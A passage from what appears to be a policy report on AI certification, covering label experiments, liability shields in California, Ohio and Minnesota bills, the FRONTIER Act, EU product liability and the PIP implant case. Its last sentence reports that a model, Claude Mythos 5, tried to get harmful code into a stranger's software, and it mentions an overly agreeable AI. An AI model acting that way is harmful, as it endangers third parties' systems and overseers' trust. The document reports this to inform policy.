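The argument also no longer applies when certification is compulsory, because nobody has to be persuaded to apply. Harbaugh and Rasmusen checked this against environmental labels. Of 174 voluntary labels in developed countries, only 5 gave exact or fine grades, whereas all 5 mandatory labels did. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance met a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use. A law that makes developers of frontier models take an examination should therefore also make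 the examiner publish the measured results with the verdict, except for details that would help an attacker.

### From a company's procedures to its model

Published results would not help a reader who misunderstands what the examiner looked at. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for how an organisation manages AI, is especially easy to misread, because a company that holds the certificate usually sells AI as well. Suppose developer D gets one. The claim might change as it passes from person to person:

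1. The auditor's certificate states that D's management system for developing language models meets ISO/IEC 42001.
2. D's website states that D is "ISO/IEC 42001 certified".
3. A customer's purchasing department ticks a box marked "certified AI supplier".
4. An employee there asks whether she may give model M her clients' files, and a colleague replies that M is certified.

The employee now relies on an examination of M that never took place, though nobody in this chain meant to deceive anyone. SimeonOnSecurity, a computer-security blog, compares ISO/IEC 42001 with ISO 27001, the older standard for information security, and notes that companies certified under ISO 27001 still suffer break-ins. Similarly, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not evidence that a model resists attacks or that an agent stays within its permissions.

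Certificates have given shoppers false assurance before. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) describes 1999 research on WebTrust, a seal for online shops' business and security practices. The seal raised customers' expectations of the shops' products, which its issuer had not assessed.

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways a certificate can fail. A company may not do what the certificate states, as when a French manufacturer with an approved quality system filled breast implants with industrial silicone. Or the company may meet the standard without achieving the standard's purpose. For example, a developer could keep excellent records of its risk assessments for a model and still assess the wrong risks.

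A certificate for a management system can still be useful. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, the equivalent standard for environmental management, which found that certified companies were more likely to have the practices it requires, and that companies with those practices had better environmental performance. Well-run companies may be more likely to apply, but the certificate would still be informative. It can also cover things buyers couldn't discover by using the product, such as how thoroughly the developer tested it. The purchasing department would be right to prefer D to a similar supplier without the certificate, as long as somebody else checked M.

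### Whether people rely on labels

False assurance does harm only if people act on it, and the evidence that AI labels change what people do is thin. Most of it comes from online experiments in which participants imagine a situation and answer questions about trust.

Tausch and colleagues asked 520 people to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest some of it. One group had an AI adviser with no stated checks, another had one with a certificate from TÜV, a well-known German testing organisation, and a third had one with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly. A fourth group had a human adviser. Trust in the three AI advisers was almost the same, at 3.16, 3.06 and 3.04 on a five-point scale. On average, people gave them about €52,000, €54,000 and €56,000 to invest, differences that could easily be due to chance.

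However, people who read about a proof were more confident that they understood the adviser than those who read about no checks, although few could have followed such a proof. This is a mild form of false assurance. The description of the certified adviser also warned that the certificate did not ensure the AI worked correctly. Few real labels include such a warning, so a real certificate might have more influence.

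Other studies have found mixed effects of labels on trust. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed a representative sample of 302, and found evidence that labels can communicate that an AI system is trustworthy. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally made no difference, except to people who trusted the institution behind the seal. If that is right, a weak certificate does the most damage when a trusted institution issues it. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) calls for careful evaluation of labels because their effects on trust are not universal. One possible explanation it mentions for the mixed results is that labels matter most for systems that people already find moderately trustworthy.

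A certificate's wording may also matter. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" made people see the AI as more benevolent, though it did not significantly change their judgements of particular situations. Chatbots already sound like people, so certifiers should probably avoid calling them "trustworthy".

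People's opinion of an AI system is also a poor guide to how much it influences them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people and an AI system that was too ready to agree with its users. Labels warning of this slightly reduced people's trust in the system, by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, but had little effect on how far they followed its advice. A favourable label might likewise change opinions more than behaviour, though it may not work the same way as a warning.

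The most worrying result is that certification can make people less vigilant. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a vendor's summary of the research, reports an experiment in which 644 people used AI to identify bacterial infestations. Certification at first raised trust and reduced vigilance, but the effects diminished once people had used the system. That is less reassuring for rare or hidden mistakes than for ones users can see, because someone who has seen 200 good answers has little reason to suspect the next.

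A certificate could even become false if it makes people less careful. The letting agency's assistant P met its limit only because employees caught nearly all of its seriously wrong drafts, and they may read the drafts less carefully once P is certified.

### Buying without a certificate

Defenders of certification can reply that buyers can also be falsely assured without certificates. Such buyers rely on reputation, advertising and the opinions of friends, and a developer with a large marketing budget can make a dangerous model look respectable. A small developer with a safe model may have no affordable way to prove it. Cihon and colleagues point out that users typically lack the data and expertise to judge an AI system themselves. Certification can also improve the products. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) shows in a theoretical model that sellers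 have more reason to produce good quality with a certifier than without one, though less than if buyers were fully informed.

The reply is a good one, but it assumes that buyers don't give up other precautions when they see a certificate. Suppose a buyer can try out a model before she commits herself, and that her trial detects half of the unsafe models without rejecting any safe ones. With the numbers from the start of this section, her chance of ending up with an unsafe model is:

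| Certificate | She runs her own trial | She skips it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 20% |
| The test passes 30% of unsafe models | 4% | 7% |
| The test passes 80% of unsafe models | 10% | 17% |

The better test lowers her risk from 11 to 7 per cent even if she skips her own trial. The weaker test lowers it very slightly if she still runs the trial. But if she skips the trial because of the weaker test's certificate, her risk rises from 11 to 17 per cent, and she would have been safer without the certificate.

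She cannot tell which row she is in, because both tests produce the same mark. A certifier could help by rechecking a random sample of certified models, as the engineers in Gujarat did with the chimneys. It could use tests that the models' developers have not seen and publish how many models fail.

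## What a certificate does to liability

A buyer may never find out that the certificate they relied on was weak, but someone who is injured has a reason to find out and may go to court. Suppose a hospital uses an agent built on model M to restock its drug cabinets. The agent mixes up two drugs with similar names, a nurse gives a patient the wrong one, and the drug damages the patient's kidneys. The patient sues D, M's developer, and D shows the court that M had a valid safety certificate.

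Depending on the law, the certificate could have any of these effects, from the weakest to the strongest:

| Effect | What happens in the patient's case |
|---|---|
| None | The court ignores the certificate |
| Evidence of care | The jury hears about the certificate and decides how much it is worth |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court assumes that D is not at fault until the patient disproves it |
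| Complete defence | D wins by proving that the certificate was valid, however careless D was |
| Bar on suit | The court dismisses the case, usually before the patient can demand D's internal documents |

### The usual American rule

US courts normally treat compliance with a safety regulation as evidence of care. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, a summary of court decisions that judges often follow, a jury may count compliance in the maker's favour but still find the product defective. A product that does not comply counts as defective with respect to the risks the regulation was meant to reduce. This difference makes sense if regulations are minimum requirements, which may be out of date or may not cover the danger that injured the claimant.

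Following industry practice is not a complete defence either. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the tugs' owner liable anyway, since a whole industry can be careless. D therefore could not win just by showing that it had tested M as thoroughly as its rivals tested theirs.

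### Pacemakers and balloon catheters

Legislatures can give an approval more force than this, and the US Congress did so for medical devices in 1976. The law prevents states from imposing safety requirements on a device that differ from or add to the federal ones. In two cases against the manufacturer Medtronic, the Supreme Court decided when the law also stops patients from suing under state law.

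In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a woman needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker through its lighter procedure, which requires a new device to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. These reviews took about 20 hours on average, compared with 1,200 for full approval. The Court let her sue, partly because the FDA had compared the pacemaker with an older device without establishing that the pacemaker's design was safe.

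In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst during a man's heart surgery. The FDA had given this device full approval, which involves examining the design, label and manufacturing methods and weighing the benefits against the risks. The maker must then build the device as approved. The Supreme Court held, eight to one, that the patient's claims under state law could not proceed. It reasoned that a jury sees the injured patient but not the patients the same design helped. A patient can still sue under state law if the maker broke the federal requirements.

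Even a thorough approval blocks lawsuits only if the law provides for it. The 1976 law does not cover drugs. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court allowed a musician who had lost an arm after an injection to sue the drug's maker, although the FDA had approved the warning label. The drug approval system, which Geoffrey Hinton wants to copy for AI, therefore leaves makers open to many lawsuits.

If an AI law did block lawsuits, the medical cases suggest that the protection should depend on how thorough the examination was. A 30-day test of a general-purpose model looks much more like a pacemaker's clearance than a catheter's full approval, and the examiners might not have considered hospital drug cabinets.

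### How California's SB 813 lost its shield

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025), as rewritten in March 2025, would have made a certificate from a state-designated private organisation a complete defence against claims for personal injury or property damage, except claims of intentional misconduct. The defence would have applied if the model or application was certified at the time of the injury.

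The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), an analysis for the April hearing, called the defence "near total immunity". It would have protected anyone who used a certified product as well as its developer. In the committee's example, a company finds serious safety problems in the certified software of its self-driving cars but puts them on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The family could not sue either the company or the developer. The committee added that companies would have a reason not to look for dangers in a certified product, so that nobody could later accuse them of causing harm intentionally.

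*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), from the California Senate Committee on Appropriations, describes the May version of the bill. The bill's author had agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. Users of the product lost their protection, and a claimant could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it.

That retreat was much larger than it may appear, because a patient who sues a developer for carelessness already has to prove the carelessness. A presumption that disappears when she produces evidence of it gives the developer very little. The presumption would have mattered mainly when a patient could show that M harmed her but not what D did wrong.

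By January 2026 the presumption had gone too. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) describes a bill rewritten around a state commission and independent verifiers. As of June, the commission was to publish one set of standards for complying with state law and a more demanding set for safety, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). Nobody would have been liable solely for failing to meet one of these standards. The final law dropped the commission and both sets of standards but kept this liability rule.

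California's final law, as reproduced by CalMatters, has one sentence on how courts should treat an audit. If someone claims that an AI system caused harm, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". This is close to the ordinary American rule. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent claimants, had argued for this in 2025, telling the Senate committee that courts could already consider a company's compliance.

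The sentence still leaves lawyers room to argue. It makes an audit relevant whatever the result, so D could mention one that went badly, though the patient's lawyer would then presumably read out the findings. It is also unclear which standards count, because the final law mainly requires the state agency to identify criteria for choosing verifiers. Audits remain voluntary under SB 813.

### The Ohio and Minnesota bills

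Two other states have considered stronger protection. Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, a certificate from a licensed verifier would create a presumption against liability if three conditions were met. The certificate must have been valid at the time of the injury, the injury must have come from a risk that the verifier was licensed to check and did check, and the product must belong to the part of the market that the licence covers. Sensibly, M's certificate would not help D against the hospital patient if it covered only hacking.

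The presumption would be very hard to rebut. The patient would need "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than civil courts usually require, that the defendant caused the injury by doing something on a list. The list includes reckless misconduct, misleading the verifier, hiding newly discovered risks and ignoring the verifier's corrections. It leaves out ordinary carelessness, so in practice the presumption is a complete defence for developers who were only careless. If D had tested M badly but honestly, the patient would lose even if she could prove the bad testing beyond doubt.

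The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026) sets the same three conditions but does not specify how a claimant can overcome the presumption. Under Minnesota's general rules of evidence, a presumption normally requires the other side only to produce some evidence against it and does not change who must prove the case. The Minnesota bill may therefore protect developers much less than the Ohio bill, although their wording is almost the same.

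| Text | Effect of a certificate or audit | How a claimant can overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| California, March 2025 | Complete defence for any defendant | By proving intentional misconduct |
| California, May 2025 | Presumption that the developer took reasonable care | By introducing contrary evidence |
| California, as enacted | Evidence | She does not need to |
| Ohio bill | Presumption against liability for the risks checked | By clear and convincing evidence of listed misconduct that caused the injury |
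| Minnesota bill | The same presumption | Not specified |

Both bills also let a verifier change its requirements as soon as it notifies the state, which then has six months to reject the change. During that time, a certificate issued under weak new requirements would apparently protect a developer as much as any other certificate would.

Both bills also require the state to revoke a verifier's licence if a certified model causes material harm of the kind the verifier was supposed to prevent, unless the state gives the verifier a chance to fix the problem. So the same accident could put the verifier out of business while the developer relied on the verifier's certificate to defeat the victim's claim.

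### A safeguard that stops paying for itself

Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year. A safeguard that costs $2 million a year would halve that chance and so prevent $5 million of expected harm a year. Society gains $3 million a year if the developer buys it.

A developer that has to pay for the harm will buy the safeguard, because doing so lowers its total expected cost from $10 million to $7 million. But if a certificate gives the developer complete protection from liability and doesn't require the safeguard, the developer saves $2 million by leaving it out. A developer need not be unusually greedy to do this, since an employee who proposed the safeguard would have to justify spending $2 million on something that neither the law nor the certificate requires.

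Weaker protection may not change the developer's decision. If victims would recover their losses in a share *q* of cases, the safeguard saves the developer *q* × $5 million, so it is worth buying only if *q* is more than 40 per cent. It would still be worth buying under a presumption that reduced *q* from 80 to 70 per cent, but not under one that reduced it to 10 per cent, as the Ohio rule might.

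However, liability gives too little incentive if the developer cannot pay. A company with only $300 million can lose no more than that. The safeguard would then reduce its expected loss from $3 million to $1.5 million, which is less than the safeguard costs. A certificate that required the safeguard could do better, even with a full shield. If the certificate costs $0.5 million a year, the options compare like this:

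| | Developer able to pay $1 billion | Developer able to pay $300 million |
|---|---|---|
| No certificate | Buys the safeguard ($7 million, against $10 million without it) | Does not buy it ($3.5 million, against $3 million without it) |
| Full shield, safeguard not required | Does not buy it ($0.5 million, against $2.5 million with it) | Does not buy it ($0.5 million, against $2.5 million with it) |
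| Full shield, safeguard required | Buys it ($2.5 million) | Buys it ($2.5 million) |

The figures are the developer's expected yearly costs. With the first kind of shield, the richer developer drops a safeguard it would otherwise have bought, and the expected harm doubles from $5 million to $10 million. With the second kind, the poorer developer adds a safeguard it would otherwise have left out. Even the largest companies may be in the poorer developer's position when the risk is a pandemic, because the damage could be far more than any company could pay for. But victims get no compensation under either shield.

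The effect of shielding developers from liability therefore depends on whether the certificate requires the right safeguards, and keeps requiring them as people discover new ones. A liable developer has a reason to adopt a useful safeguard as soon as it learns of it, while a shielded developer can wait until the verifier updates its list. The Ohio bill partly addresses this problem, since a developer that hides a newly discovered risk can lose its protection. But a developer that never looks for new risks has nothing to hide, so the verifier would have to make it keep looking.

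### Would developers volunteer without a shield?

The main argument for a shield is that companies need a reason to join a voluntary scheme. Fathom, the group that sponsored SB 813, wanted companies to accept a higher standard of care in a particular area, such as children's safety, in return for protection from some lawsuits. Its co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios' *Bill spotlight* that this would create "a system of less risk than the industry standard". If most developers would otherwise do very little, having them meet a good verifier's standards could prevent more harm than the blocked lawsuits would have.

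The law firm Pillsbury called the original SB 813 a "certification shield" and advised clients to include certification in their legal defence planning. This advice supports the claim that companies would join the scheme. It also suggests that many would join for the protection and would then prefer the least demanding verifier that offered it.

But other evidence suggests that a shield is neither sufficient nor necessary to win companies' support. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet both opposed the 2025 bill despite its near-total immunity, objecting to its vague requirements and the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies, among other things. Their opposition doesn't show how individual companies would have behaved under the scheme, but it does show that immunity did not outweigh the industry's other concerns. OpenAI, however, supported the final version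 of SB 813, which had no shield.

Customers can also create the incentive to get certified. Tens of thousands of organisations have certificates under ISO 27001, the information-security standard, largely because business customers ask for them. *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a leaflet supporting independent verifiers posted on the Minnesota House's website, presents legal protection as something a state "could choose" to add to a "gold standard" seal, and argues that the seal would give safer companies an advantage "no matter the exact carrot". If that is right, a state should try the scheme without legal protection first, since adding it later would be much easier than taking it away from companies that had come to rely on it.

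The Senate committee reported that Fathom hoped to become one of the certifying bodies and that it thought only a handful of organisations were qualified. Legal protection for certified products would increase demand for a service Fathom hoped to sell, although its argument could still be right.

The law can require the largest developers to undergo assessment, as the FRONTIER Act would, and then there is no need to reward them with a liability shield. If legislators still want a shield, they could combine it with a compensation fund. The AI bills offer companies a shield without such a fund. Since the late 1980s, Americans injured by common childhood vaccines have been able to claim from a fund financed by a tax on each dose, without proving that anyone was at fault. In return, the law limits lawsuits against the manufacturers.

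Some legislators want to move in the opposite direction. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on a House Democrat's draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers.

### Suing the verifier

The injured patient might also sue the organisation that certified M. American courts have sometimes allowed such suits. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes that carried the seal of *Good Housekeeping* magazine. A California court held that she could sue the magazine's publisher, because it had encouraged shoppers to rely on its judgement and might not have examined the shoes with reasonable care.

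Courts have been more protective of accountants. In a 1931 case, New York's highest court refused to hold careless auditors liable to a lender that had relied on a company's accounts, because almost anybody might rely on such accounts and the losses could be unlimited. But the auditors could still be held liable for fraud.

The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act would give AI verifiers much broader protection than this. If a catastrophic risk of a model materialized, a licensed verifier that had assessed the model would be immune from all claims for loss under federal and state law. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the bill defines by reference to a law that protects makers of emergency vaccines and medicines. Even extreme carelessness would not meet that definition, which requires that the verifier intentionally acted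 to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew it had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded a risk so great that the harm would very probably outweigh the benefit.

The victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. She could not demand the verifier's documents until the court had ruled on any motion to dismiss, even though she would probably struggle to show the verifier's intent without them. A verifier that had followed the bill and the government's rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

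Suppose a developer bribes a verifier to ignore a dangerous flaw, and the model then destroys $5 billion of computer equipment without physically injuring anyone. The owners could not recover anything from the verifier, even with a recording of the bribe. The verifier would lose its licence, and prosecutors might charge its staff under other laws, but the bill sets no fine for verifiers that lie in a report.

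The immunity applies only to incidents large enough to meet the bill's definition of a catastrophe. A careless verifier might therefore have to compensate the victims if an accident injured ten people but not if it injured a thousand.

Some protection is reasonable, because a verifier might earn a few million dollars a year from each client, while the damages from a single catastrophe would be many times what it could pay. Insurers might refuse to cover that risk, and then nobody competent would apply for a licence. Capping damages, perhaps at a multiple of the verifier's fees, would solve this problem and still give the verifier a financial reason to be careful. If verifiers are fully immune instead, the main threat to a bad one is losing its licence. The auditors in Gujarat faced the same threat, and most of them still reported false readings.

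The bill gives developers no such protection. It leaves in place state laws that apply to everyone and do not single out AI developers, which should include ordinary negligence and product liability law. D could use a favourable opinion from its verifier as evidence, and the patient could use an unfavourable one.

### The new EU rules on defective products

In Europe, the patient would have an easier claim. The new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product. The patient would have to prove that the product was defective and caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless. She could sue the maker of the finished product and, if a defective component caused the injury, the component's maker.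 D could therefore be liable for M even if another company had built the hospital's agent. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination or financial losses by themselves, so an applicant whom the hiring tool T ranked unfairly would need to rely on other laws. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help people prove that an AI provider was at fault, but abandoned it in 2025.

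If the claimant shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm she suffered, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the defendant can try to prove otherwise. For example, if the law required the hospital's agent to record its actions and it kept no records, the patient would not need to work out what had gone wrong inside M. The court can also order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the defendant refuses.

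For now, claimants will get little help from the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Courts may also have to decide whether a developer's duty to assess systemic risks counts as a product safety requirement.

Following the rules helps a defendant much less. Courts take safety requirements into account when they decide how much safety the public is entitled to expect, and a certificate makes it harder for the claimant to show that the product violated a requirement. But compliance is a defence only if the law caused the defect, for example by requiring a feature that made the product dangerous. If the rules failed to require a useful safeguard, the maker remains liable because it was free to add it. In the $2 million example, a certified developer in Europe would therefore still have a reason to buy the safeguard.

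A maker can also escape liability in most member states if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A certificate is weak evidence of this because it shows that one examiner did not find the defect, while the defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available. The maker remains responsible for defects that it introduces through later updates or leaves in place by failing to supply a necessary security update.

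### The PIP breast implants

The directive does not make notified bodies liable for the products they approve. Whether a victim can sue one depends mostly on national law, as thousands of women discovered after the collapse of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants.

The German certification company TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in 1997. PIP later filled many of its implants with a cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel, and hid the evidence when inspectors came. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. It did not examine PIP's business records or order tests of the implants.

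In March 2010, French government inspectors uncovered the fraud after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, about 300,000 women, possibly more, had PIP implants worldwide. A French court later sentenced the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison. But PIP had gone bankrupt, and its insurance covered only women operated on in France, so many victims sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland.

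One of them was Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who received the implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She demanded €40,000, arguing that inspecting PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law required of a notified body.

In February 2017, the EU court held that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but that they had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, they had to do everything necessary to find out. National law would determine whether a notified body that failed in these duties had to compensate patients. The German court then rejected Schmitt's claim because nothing showed that TÜV Rheinland had received such evidence. In 2020, in a case brought by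 a health insurer, the German court accepted that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients, and sent the case back to a lower court.

French courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A court in Toulon found the company liable in 2013, and an appeal court reversed that judgment in 2015. In January 2017 the Toulon court ordered the company to pay €60 million to 20,000 other women. In 2018 France's highest court overturned the 2015 decision, and in May 2021 the Paris court of appeal found the company negligent in a case involving about 2,700 women. Part of the case against TÜV Rheinland was that PIP had bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it was making, which anyone comparing the two figures could have seen.

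Courts in neighbouring countries reached different conclusions about the same eight visits, and some women waited more than ten years for an answer. The EU has since tightened its medical device rules to require notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. The AI Act requires periodic audits of a provider's quality system, but it does not specify that any must be unannounced. It also requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless their state takes on the risk, so a victim who wins in court should at least be able to collect damages.

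If courts apply the 2017 ruling to AI, a notified body's liability may depend on what it learned about a model after approving a product built on it. TÜV Rheinland escaped liability in Germany because nobody could show that it had been warned. An AI examiner would find it harder to argue that it had not been warned, because developers and government institutes now publish many of the failures they find in models. For example, when the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software, anyone who had certified a product with the same weights had reason to re-examine it.
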